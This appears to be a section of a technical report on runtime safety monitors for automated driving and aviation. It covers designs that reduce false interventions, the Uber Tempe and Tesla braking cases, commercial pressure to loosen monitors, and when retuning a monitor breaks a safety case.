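A designer can replace worst-case assumptions with measurements. In the RSS example of two cars at 30 m/s, the minimum distance was 83 metres because the rule assumed the rear car might brake at only 4 m/s². If the car measures its tyre grip and finds that it can brake at 7 m/s², the distance falls to 30 metres, and the monitor needs to intervene far less often on a dry road. But if the measurement is wrong and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it is following 53 metres too closely, so the component that measures grip also needs a high integrity level.

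A car can also adjust the envelope before its brakes get weaker. Hoffmann and colleagues designed a monitor that receives data from the car's protection mechanisms and predicts when one of them will restrict braking. The monitor changes the RSS values in advance, so the car can increase its distance gradually and avoid an abrupt intervention. They proved that their version keeps the safety guarantees of RSS, and the checks used less than 1% of the computer's processing capacity. They demonstrated the driving behaviour only in simulators.

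Monitors that calculate where other vehicles could go can avoid some false interventions by checking a shorter part of the plan. In the earlier example, another car's possible positions spanned about 50 metres after three seconds but only 5.5 metres after one. A three-second path might therefore fail the check even though its first second is safe.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe a method by Gruber and Althoff in which the monitor approves the beginning of a path if the car can still reach safety afterwards. By the time the car has driven that part, new measurements have ruled out many of the other car's possible movements. The monitor can stay just as cautious about other drivers, but it must find and check a new fallback before the car reaches the end of each approved part. If it can't do so in time, the car has to carry out the last approved fallback, even if the road ahead is clear.

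### Changing the command as little as possible

Most of the monitors described so far switch between the planner and a separate fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, the safety filter, which picks the safe command closest to the planner's.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped van and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop, so at a distance of 45 metres it has 20 metres to spare. A switching monitor could wait until nothing was left to spare and then brake fully. A filter could instead limit how quickly the spare distance shrinks. If the car's acceleration is u, its speed is v and its hardest braking is b, the spare distance s shrinks at a rate of v·(1 + u/b). Requiring this rate to be no more than k·s gives

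u ≤ b × (k·s/v − 1)

where k is a constant that the engineer chooses. With k set to 1 per second, the car may keep its speed but not accelerate when it has 20 metres to spare. If it is still doing 20 m/s with 10 metres to spare, it has to brake at 4 m/s² or more. With nothing to spare, it has to brake at 8 m/s². If the planner is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing.

A lower value of k makes the filter act earlier and more gently. It may therefore intervene more often than a switching monitor, even though each change is smaller. A company that compared the two designs only by counting interventions could reject the gentler one.

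The filter doesn't correct sensing errors. If the van is a false detection, the car will still stop for it, only more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real car differs significantly from the model of it.

### Requiring a monitor to leave room for the task

Designers can also formally require that a monitor leave the machine free to work. The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), a method from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, calls this requirement permissiveness. Engineers first describe the machine as a limited number of states and mark the catastrophic ones. Software then searches for a set of interventions that makes every catastrophic state unreachable but keeps the other states reachable. In the strictest version of permissiveness, the machine must be able to get from any non-catastrophic state to any other. A weaker version requires only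 that it can reach each of them from its starting state.

A robot on wheels might tip over if it drives fast with its arm extended. A monitor that keeps the arm folded at all times prevents this, but the robot can never do its job. This monitor fails the permissiveness requirement because the robot can't reach the harmless state of driving slowly with its arm extended. A better monitor locks the arm only when the robot is driving fast and limits the speed only when the arm is extended. The robot can then reach all three harmless combinations of speed and arm position.

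Permissiveness rules out the monitor that Chow and colleagues described as perfectly sound because it never lets the car move. Engineers can also use it to find needless restrictions before anyone builds the machine. But it doesn't limit how often the monitor interrupts the machine. A monitor that stopped a robot every minute because of a faulty sensor could still meet the requirement, as long as the robot could eventually reach every harmless state. If no set of interventions meets the strict requirement, engineers have to accept a weaker requirement or give the monitor better ways to intervene.

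### Running several complete driving systems

Another weakness is that many fallbacks can only brake. The Safety Shell addresses this by running two or more complete driving systems in parallel, each with its own picture of the surroundings and its own planner. It checks every planned path against every picture. If one system's path looks dangerous, another system can take over and continue the journey, with an emergency manoeuvre only as a last resort.

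The arbiter, the component that chooses between the systems, ranks them by preference and gives each a "consideration time". In the two-system tests, the preferred system was in control and the alternative had a consideration time of 1.5 seconds. In one test, the preferred system placed a pedestrian far from the road, while the alternative correctly placed him close to it. The arbiter calculated that an emergency manoeuvre would still work for another 1.6 seconds, so it left the preferred system in control. A tenth of a second later, the remaining time had fallen to 1.5 seconds and the error was still there, so the arbiter switched. The car continued safely without an emergency stop.

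Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with simpler designs in simulations at 8 to 25 m/s. In one test, the second channel falsely detected a pedestrian in the lane. In others, two channels missed the same object or put it in the same wrong place.

| Design | Trips completed despite a ghost pedestrian | Average peak braking for the ghost | Collisions when two channels share an error |
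|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a simple fallback | 0% | 8 m/s² | 100% |
| Shared map of free space | 100% | 0.6 m/s² | 100% |
| RSS with three perception channels | 0% | 8 m/s² | 0% |
| Safety Shell with two systems | 100% | 0.2 m/s² | 100% |
| Safety Shell with three systems | 100% | 0.2 m/s² | 0% |

The Safety Shell did well with the ghost pedestrian because its second system could plan a route around it, while the simple fallback could only brake. The shared map, the remedy that Mehmed and colleagues proposed, did almost as well with only one full planner, and a second or third complete driving system is expensive.

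The third system prevented collisions in the shared-error tests because the researchers left it unaffected. If all three had missed the same pedestrian, the car would have had no way to detect the danger. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest that several systems that each need human supervision now might together be safe enough to operate without it. That depends on how rarely they share errors, and the researchers know of no method for measuring how different two systems are.

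These results show how each design handles particular errors but not how often those errors would occur on the road. The simulated systems perceived and predicted everything perfectly except for the errors the researchers inserted. The researchers set the threshold for unacceptable risk by their own sense of what felt unreasonable. They acknowledge that in a crowded street the systems might reject one another's paths and leave the car unable to move. *Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving* (2024), a follow-up in a more realistic simulator, found a significant increase in safety and availability over the individual driving systems. This supports combining systems but does not show how the combination compares with a cheaper monitor.

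### Which remedies improve discrimination

A remedy improves discrimination if it reduces false interventions without increasing missed hazards, or reduces missed hazards without increasing false interventions. Several remedies can do this or merely move the threshold, depending on how engineers use them.

| Remedy | Improves discrimination if | Only moves the threshold if |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Engineers add a channel that makes different errors | Engineers require more votes from the same channels |
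| Confirmation | The false detection is brief and the car has time to wait | The false detection persists, or waiting uses up the stopping distance |
| A less pessimistic envelope | The monitor uses better measurements or recalculates as the situation changes | Engineers assume stronger brakes or ignore unlikely manoeuvres without new evidence |

Gentle braking and safety filters mainly reduce the harm from each false intervention. The Safety Shell's ability to drive around an obstacle that isn't there does the same, although its waiting rule can also help it tell real hazards from false ones. When false interventions do less harm, engineers can lower the threshold for intervening and catch more hazards, so these remedies can improve safety even if the monitor is no better at recognising danger.

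To see what a remedy has done, engineers need the rates of false interventions and missed hazards from the same set of situations. For example, the most precise database guard that Zheng and colleagues tested blocked no harmless changes but missed some hazards that the cruder guards caught.

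## Who loosens or switches off a monitor that intervenes too often?

Drivers turn off warnings that annoy them, pilots have silenced alarms they believed were false, and developers have programmed cars to wait before braking. The best-documented case among developers is Uber, which told investigators it had delayed emergency braking because of false alarms. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. There is much less evidence that companies loosen their monitors to make money. That claim usually rests on employees' allegations or on what a company stood to gain.

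### How false alarms change people's responses

False alarms can make people respond less often, or more slowly, to real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. Someone who responds to a quarter of alarms and can't tell which are real will, on average, miss three-quarters of the real ones.

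People who can check an alarm against other information may be less likely to ignore true alarms after many false ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues studied 495 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft getting too close together. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but the study found no sign that they ignored more true alerts or responded later. They had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded. A driver who gets a collision warning two seconds before impact has far less opportunity to check it.

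Drivers' reactions also depend on the kind of false alarm. In a driving simulator study, Lees and Lee (2007) found that alarms with no apparent cause reduced drivers' trust and made them less likely to respond to later warnings, while unnecessary but understandable alarms did not. A monitor that brakes for a shadow may therefore lose a driver's trust sooner than one that brakes a little early for a real van.

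All three studies involved warnings, which people can ignore. But a driver who distrusts a monitor that brakes by itself has to override it or switch it off.

### Drivers and pilots who switch it off

In a 2019 survey of American car owners, the research company J.D. Power found that 23% of those with lane-keeping systems considered the alerts annoying. Of these owners, 61% sometimes disabled the system, compared with 21% of those who didn't consider the alerts annoying. The survey relied on people's own accounts, so it doesn't show how often the systems were off.

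For *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) checked the settings of 983 cars that owners had brought to dealerships. Systems that prevent front-end crashes were on in 93% of the cars that had them, while lane-keeping and lane-departure systems were on in only 51%. This fits the idea that people turn off the systems that interrupt them most, since carmakers tune emergency braking to act late and rarely. But the gap could also arise because some cars make one system harder to turn off than another, or turn it back on at every start.

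If drivers can switch a monitor off, a less sensitive one may protect more people. The invented monitor from earlier missed 0.2% of hazards at a threshold of 3.5 m/s² and 4% at 4.5 m/s², but it made 23 times as many false interventions at the lower threshold. If those extra interventions led 5% of drivers to switch it off, about 5.2% of hazards would get no intervention, compared with 4% at the higher threshold. This is a legitimate safety reason to loosen a monitor, but it doesn't apply to a robotaxi, whose passengers can't disable the monitor.

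Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s out of dives, also had to avoid impeding pilots, because one needless climb during a low-level mission could persuade a crew to switch it off. The crew would then lose the protection that Hobbs and colleagues describe in an incident from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

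On 9 May 2012, a terrain warning sounded on a Sukhoi Superjet during a demonstration flight near Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that the captain assumed the terrain database was wrong and switched off the warning. The aircraft hit a mountain 38 seconds after the warning first sounded, killing all 45 people on board. In the investigators' simulation, the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning.

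Organisations can also switch off a monitor. The US Federal Aviation Administration had disabled a system that warns controllers about low-flying aircraft across almost all of its coverage area at Guam, to limit nuisance alarms. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended into a hill near the airport, killing 228 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, listed the disabled system as a contributing factor. The agency had disabled it to make the controllers' work manageable, and no company stood to profit.

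### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

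| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
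| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, and too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

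The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people doing so.

Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to delay braking in an emergency. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force faster than 5 m/s³. It told the NTSB that it had added the delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms could cause unnecessary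 extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have changed little, because the collision was already unavoidable within Uber's limits and the alarm would only have sounded a second earlier. If the car had instead braked immediately to soften the impact, it would have started 1.2 seconds before the crash, about 22 metres from Herzberg. Under Uber's limit on how quickly the braking force could change, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash (20 m/s³), the speed would have been about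 24 mph. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes. Tefft (2011), in a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, put a pedestrian's average risk of death at 10% at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. Without Uber's precautions against false braking, Herzberg might therefore have had a good chance of survival, but the car could have avoided her altogether only if the software had recognised the danger sooner.

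Uber had some reason to worry about hard braking. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

### The missing backups

When Uber's system was driving, it switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Many accounts instead treat it as another precaution against false alarms.

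Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably better than the real system would have achieved. But in a separate track test in Britain, a standard XC90 also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

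With both kinds of braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. Uber told the NTSB that the change to one operator allowed it to run more test cars. Running more cars is the clearest operational motive documented in the case, but it doesn't explain why Uber delayed the braking.

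### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

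The board accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre, as Uber's one-second delay did, may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected because Uber had combined the delay with a rule against braking for an unavoidable crash, and had removed other protection without fully replacing it.

Uber later eliminated the delay in stages, allowed hard braking to soften a crash and made Volvo's emergency braking available alongside its own system. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined the cars to a one-mile loop. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so its software can wait longer before deciding. Removing the delay might still have increased false alarms at the old speed.

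### What Uber's employees alleged

The claim that there was pressure to impress Uber's management comes from the press, and the NTSB's findings don't mention it. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of the self-driving unit and reviewed internal documents. The employees alleged that senior leaders were preoccupied with giving the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a pleasant demonstration ride. Uber had originally scheduled the ride for around April 2018, according to Matousek and Bort in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*.

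According to a news report reposted by HITB, engineers were asked in a November 2017 document to think about "rider experience metrics" and to try to limit "bad experiences" to one per ride. Two days later, an email announced that Uber was turning off the car's ability to make emergency decisions on its own, such as slamming on the brakes. 4brad's blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* suggests that a limit of one might have mattered because people forgive one foolish stop during a demonstration but not three.

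Uber's wish to reduce false alarms is documented, but the claim that it did so partly for the sake of a demonstration remains an allegation. The timing is suggestive, and the reporters cite documents as well as anonymous employees. Still, the order of the emails doesn't prove that the first caused the second, and Uber's engineers could have worried about false braking without any demonstration. Business Insider later reported that Khosrowshahi and the head of the unit addressed the allegations at a staff meeting.

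The NTSB's preliminary findings have caused some confusion. Automotive Fleet's *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicles Rely on Humans to Brake in Emergencies* (2018) reported that Uber didn't enable emergency braking under computer control, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to the more precise final report, Uber's own software could brake hard after the delay if that would prevent the crash, and Volvo's separate system was off for technical reasons.

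### Tesla switches emergency braking off for a day

In October 2021, Tesla disabled emergency braking on some customers' cars because the system was braking falsely. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company released new software late on Saturday 23 October to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving feature. By the next morning, it was receiving reports of false collision warnings and false emergency braking.

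A communication fault between two chips had made the camera software run inconsistently after a car woke from a standby mode. The software then calculated negative speeds for other vehicles, which could make a car travelling ahead seem to be coming closer. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update where drivers hadn't installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the warnings and emergency braking, restored earlier software, or both. The filing doesn't give the number of cars that lost emergency braking. Tesla released a fix on Monday morning and turned the functions back on in cars that had installed it.

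In an amended filing in December, Tesla put the total at 11,728 cars and reported 39 customer complaints but no known crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had publicly acknowledged on the Sunday that there were problems with the release (Claims Journal, 2021).

A rough calculation suggests that Tesla's decision was reasonable, and that a temporary switch-off can be safe if someone is certain to reverse it. If all 11,728 cars drove an average of 33 miles without emergency braking, they would cover about 390,000 miles and have about 0.08 extra front-to-rear crashes, at the rates given earlier in this report. If each of the 39 complaints involved one hard-braking event as risky as those in the Cruise investigation, those events would add about 0.05 crashes, and many more false events might have followed if Tesla had done nothing. But if emergency braking had stayed off for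 a year, the same fleet could have had about 30 extra crashes.

Tesla's documented motive was safety; it said that unexpected braking could increase the risk of a rear-end collision. Tesla also had a commercial interest in ending an embarrassing fault quickly, but nothing in the filings shows that this affected the decision. NHTSA opened a larger investigation of Tesla's braking the following February, but it concerned different complaints.

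### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has openly tried to make its cars less hesitant. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that they had begun to drive more like New York taxis. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco. Waymo has therefore partly documented the commercial reason itself. It also argues that assertive driving is more predictable for other road users, which is plausible because a car that hesitates at every gap can confuse them.

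None of this shows that Waymo loosened a safety monitor. A company can make a planner more willing to change lanes without changing the limits on its behaviour. An outsider who sees the car take a smaller gap can't tell whether the planner, the monitor or both have changed.

Traffic violations don't settle the question either. In May 2026, the Dallas Observer described a video of a Waymo that appeared to run a red light in Dallas. Waymo said the light was heavily dimmed. If so, the car may have failed to recognise the signal rather than taken more risk. The newspaper also reported that Austin had recorded two cases that year of automated vehicles failing to stop for school buses, but that count isn't limited to Waymo and doesn't show why the cars kept going.

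The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 6 May 2026 into another company, Avride, whose cars carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. The agency wrote that 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Its videos show Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. An operator was in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury.

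Only the lane changes clearly suggest overly assertive driving. A car that hits a stationary object may have failed to detect it or misjudged its position.

Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed in August, covers 223 driving systems. The company acknowledged that its software could carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", sometimes leaving the operator too little time to intervene. To fix this, Avride released updates between January and March that added limits on sideways movement and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. Avride says that these updates resolved the problem and had reached every affected car by 27 April, before the investigation began. In August, it was still rolling out a further update that warns the operator of a possible collision.

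The filing doesn't say whether Avride had loosened any limits or had never set them tightly enough. It refers to 21 incidents, and NHTSA's opening document to 16 crashes. Avride said that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events. It added, in a statement quoted in The Autopian's *This autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes with safety drivers*, that it had made changes in response to each incident reported between December and March while its operations grew.

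A commercial motive can only be inferred here. Avride began carrying passengers in Dallas on 3 December 2025, and Shepardson (2026) reported that its fleet was growing by dozens of cars a month. A growing passenger service has reason to want its cars to keep moving, but neither NHTSA nor Avride links the crashes to a commercial decision.

### Why developers want fewer interventions

Developers may loosen a monitor too far without being reckless, because they see far more false interventions than missed hazards. With the invented monitor at a threshold of 4 m/s², engineers would receive about 1,000 reports of needless braking for each missed hazard, even though one missed hazard might do as much harm as hundreds of false interventions. If they respond to what passengers complain about most, they will keep raising the threshold.

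Hesitation also reduces the number of trips a car can make. If an average trip takes 20 minutes and unnecessary caution adds one minute, each car completes about 5% fewer trips in a day. The company needs more cars to carry the same number of passengers, and some people will choose a faster service.

Public statistics can add to the pressure to loosen a monitor. For years, California published companies' disengagement counts, which showed how often a person took over from a test car. Suppose a car has ten disengagements in 10,000 miles, of which nine are unnecessary and one prevents a crash. Eliminating the nine would cut the rate from one per 1,000 miles to one per 10,000 without making the car less safe. Eliminating the tenth as well would cut the rate to zero, but the car would crash.

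Comparisons based on these counts can make a company look far behind. Shortly after the Tempe crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona had struggled to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention, while Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles in California. The two companies counted different things on different roads, so the gap exaggerates the difference in safety. Kyle Vogt, then a senior executive at Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagements don't show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Such counts probably encourage companies to suppress hand-overs, but they aren't evidence that any particular company did so.

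A less cautious monitor would also reduce spending on remote help. In the earlier example, where each car in the fleet asked one question an hour, halving the questions would mean about ten fewer people were needed at any moment, and several times that many fewer jobs across all shifts. In 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car and that staff assisted the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt replied that the cars received remote help only 2 to 4% of the time, and that cutting that share much further would save little money. If he was right, staff costs gave Cruise only a weak reason to make its cars ask for help less often.

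## When does loosening a monitor break the safety argument?

Loosening a monitor breaks the safety argument if the monitor then misses more hazards and nobody reworks the claims that relied on the old miss rate. This is true whether an engineer raises a threshold to spare motorcyclists from needless braking or to please passengers, because both change the same number in the safety case. Some loosening makes a car safer overall, but the company still has to redo part of the argument.

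### Three claims and the settings behind them

For a car with a doer and a monitor, the core of the safety case is usually three claims:

- The doer may fail in any way, provided its dangerous failures are rare enough.
- The monitor catches a stated share of those failures.
- The fallback is safe.

If the fallback always works, then

harmful events per hour = dangerous failures of the doer per hour × share that the monitor misses

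Terrosi and colleagues call this formula an illusory solution because the share of failures that the monitor misses depends on the kinds of failure the doer produces, as they found when they retrained a driving network. They explain that the formula is appealing because engineers can estimate its two factors separately with far less testing than they would need to measure the accident rate directly.

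The first claim needs its condition unless the monitor is perfect, but people often drop it and say only that the doer may fail in any way. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) propose a monitor so simple that assessors can estimate the probability that it has any flaw. If that probability is one in 1,000 and the doer fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours, the expected rate of harmful events is at most one per 10 million hours, excluding failures in shared parts such as a sensor. The two figures can be multiplied however the doer fails, because the monitor either has a flaw or does not.

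This cleaner argument is unavailable if designers set the threshold knowing that it will miss some hazards. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitor can be perfect only at checking the property its designers chose, for example whether the car would have to brake harder than 4 m/s². How well that property matches real danger is a separate question, and a poor match can matter more than any flaw in the monitor. A car's monitor has to infer danger from imperfect sensors, so its safety case needs a miss rate, which retuning can change.

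| Claim | What it depends on | How retuning can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The doer may fail in any way | The monitor works independently of the doer | The alarm counts only if the doer has already reported a failure |
| The monitor catches a stated share of failures | Threshold, confirmation time, the kinds of failure the doer produces | Engineers raise the threshold or lengthen the wait |
| The fallback is safe | Response time, assumed braking of both cars, the distance at which the fallback starts | The fallback starts too close to the obstacle |

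*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) treats each RSS rule as a condition paired with a response. For two cars in a lane, the condition is the minimum distance and the response is to brake. The proof shows that braking is safe if it starts before the car breaks the condition, but does not cover later braking.

In the earlier example with both cars at 30 m/s, strong brakes and a response time of 0.5 seconds, the minimum distance was 21 metres. Suppose the perception team then makes the monitor wait for five detections in a row. This adds 0.4 seconds to the response time and increases the minimum distance to 39 metres. If the rule still uses 21 metres, the rear car can, in the worst case, hit the front one at a closing speed of about 10 m/s. The proof no longer applies, even though the brakes and the fallback program are unchanged.

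An aircraft incident shows how the first claim can fail. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and a fault in the one in charge kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The alarm therefore depended on the status of the computers the monitor was supposed to check. Investigators didn't explain this design, but Littlewood and Rushby think it was plausibly meant to avoid false alarms, since the control computers had better data. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the alarm sound regardless of the computers' status.

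### How retuning moves the burden back to the planner

Suppose a company sets a target of at most one harmful event per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), and tests show that the monitor misses 1% of dangerous failures. The planner can then fail dangerously up to once every 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour) and still meet the target, because 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷.

Passengers complain about needless braking, so engineers retune the monitor, and it now misses 5% of hazards. For the invented monitor from earlier sections, raising the threshold from 4 to about 4.6 m/s² would have this effect and would eliminate nearly 90% of false interventions. But the learned planner may now fail dangerously at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once every 500,000 hours. This requirement is five times stricter than before, although neither the planner nor the evidence about it has changed.

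To show with 95% confidence that the planner meets the original limit, the company needs about 300,000 hours of driving with no dangerous planner failures, counting those the monitor caught. The new limit requires 1.5 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 300 hours a month, could collect enough data for the original limit in one month and for the new limit in five. If the company retrains the planner every month, it never gets five months of data on the same planner. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, mention the same difficulty with counting miles across several software upgrades.

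With only the original 300,000 hours, the lowest rate the company can claim is 10⁻⁵ × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour, which is five times its target. Under UL 4600, an argument is valid only if valid evidence supports every claim, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). The old test results are still accurate for the monitor that was tested, but the company no longer uses that monitor.

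The company can't adopt the new threshold and keep both the old target and the old evidence. It could collect more evidence about the planner, add a second check or drive more slowly. It could also decide that the target was stricter than necessary and defend a new one.

### Why a looser monitor can be safer

Adding a monitor to a system introduces false interventions, which are hazards too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore include the harm from both missed hazards and false interventions in their formula for a monitored system's risk. One of their examples is American Airlines flight 903 on 12 May 1997. The crew of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had detected the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate its designers considered implausible. The readings were correct, but the monitor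 treated them as a data fault and triggered a reset. A higher limit might have kept the displays on during the recovery.

Better information can also justify smaller margins, as in the earlier example of a car that measures its tyre grip. Koopman and colleagues would give each narrow set of driving conditions its own proven distance, but only where the car can tell which conditions it is in, perhaps by testing its brakes occasionally.

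The original threshold isn't necessarily the right one either. Mobileye's first paper on RSS, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), points out that a car forbidden from ever being where others could hit it would have to stay in the parking lot. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly notes that engineers assume the car in front will brake like an ordinary car, not a race car. Such assumptions balance safety against usefulness. If engineers used their judgement to set the original threshold with little data, one set later with more data may well be better.

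This is a strong case, and the invented monitor supports part of it. The table uses the earlier estimate that one missed hazard does as much harm as about 380 false interventions. It also uses the target of 10⁻⁷ for harm from misses.

| Threshold | Hazards missed | Total injuries compared with 4 m/s² | The planner may fail dangerously once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1% | | 100,000 hours |
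| 4.2 m/s² | 1.8% | 12% fewer | 180,000 hours |
| 4.6 m/s² | 5% | 52% more | 500,000 hours |

Raising the threshold to 4.2 m/s² reduces injuries even though the monitor misses nearly twice as many hazards, so a company would have a good reason to do it. But the old safety case doesn't cover the change, because it allows the planner to fail dangerously almost twice as often as the target permits with the looser monitor. Raising the threshold to 4.6 m/s² makes the car more dangerous overall. Both changes reduce complaints, so a company that tracks only false interventions can't tell which one makes the car less safe.

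### When a lower total isn't enough

A change that reduces total harm may still be unacceptable. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automated cars cut annual American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a car that was speeding and had run a red light. He expects the public to reject this outcome and thinks they would be right. In his view, acceptable safety means meeting several separate limits, and a good result on one can't make up for failing another. These limits include causing no more harm overall than human drivers and not substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group.

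A looser monitor shifts risk from the people behind the car to those in front of it, so Koopman's limits apply directly to retuning. He compares each group's risk from the car with its risk from human drivers. A car that is already much safer for pedestrians than a human driver could therefore become slightly less safe for them and still pass. A rule against any increase for anyone would block almost every change, including ones that save lives. His argument is about what people ought to accept and probably will, and the thought experiment is too extreme to show where a group's limit should be.

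Total harm can also fall when one change makes the system more dangerous, if another change reduces harm by more. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary ones, where automatic emergency braking provides the whole benefit and the computer driver is worse than a person driving the same car. A planner can subsidize a monitor in the same way. If a new planner halves the number of dangerous failures and engineers let the monitor's miss rate rise from 1% to 1.5%, harm from misses still falls by a quarter. It would have fallen by half if the miss rate had stayed at 1%. To measure the harm added by loosening the monitor, the company has to calculate the effect of the new threshold with the planner held fixed.

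### A test for legitimate retuning

Retuning a monitor can be legitimate or can erode the safety case, depending on whether the monitor missed more hazards on a fixed, independent test set and whether the company recalculated total risk, including who bears it.

| | Total risk recalculated and acceptable | Total risk not recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Misses didn't rise | Genuine improvement | Probably an improvement, but the fallback may have become more dangerous |
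| Misses rose | Deliberate trade, legitimate once the company has new evidence for the planner | Erosion |

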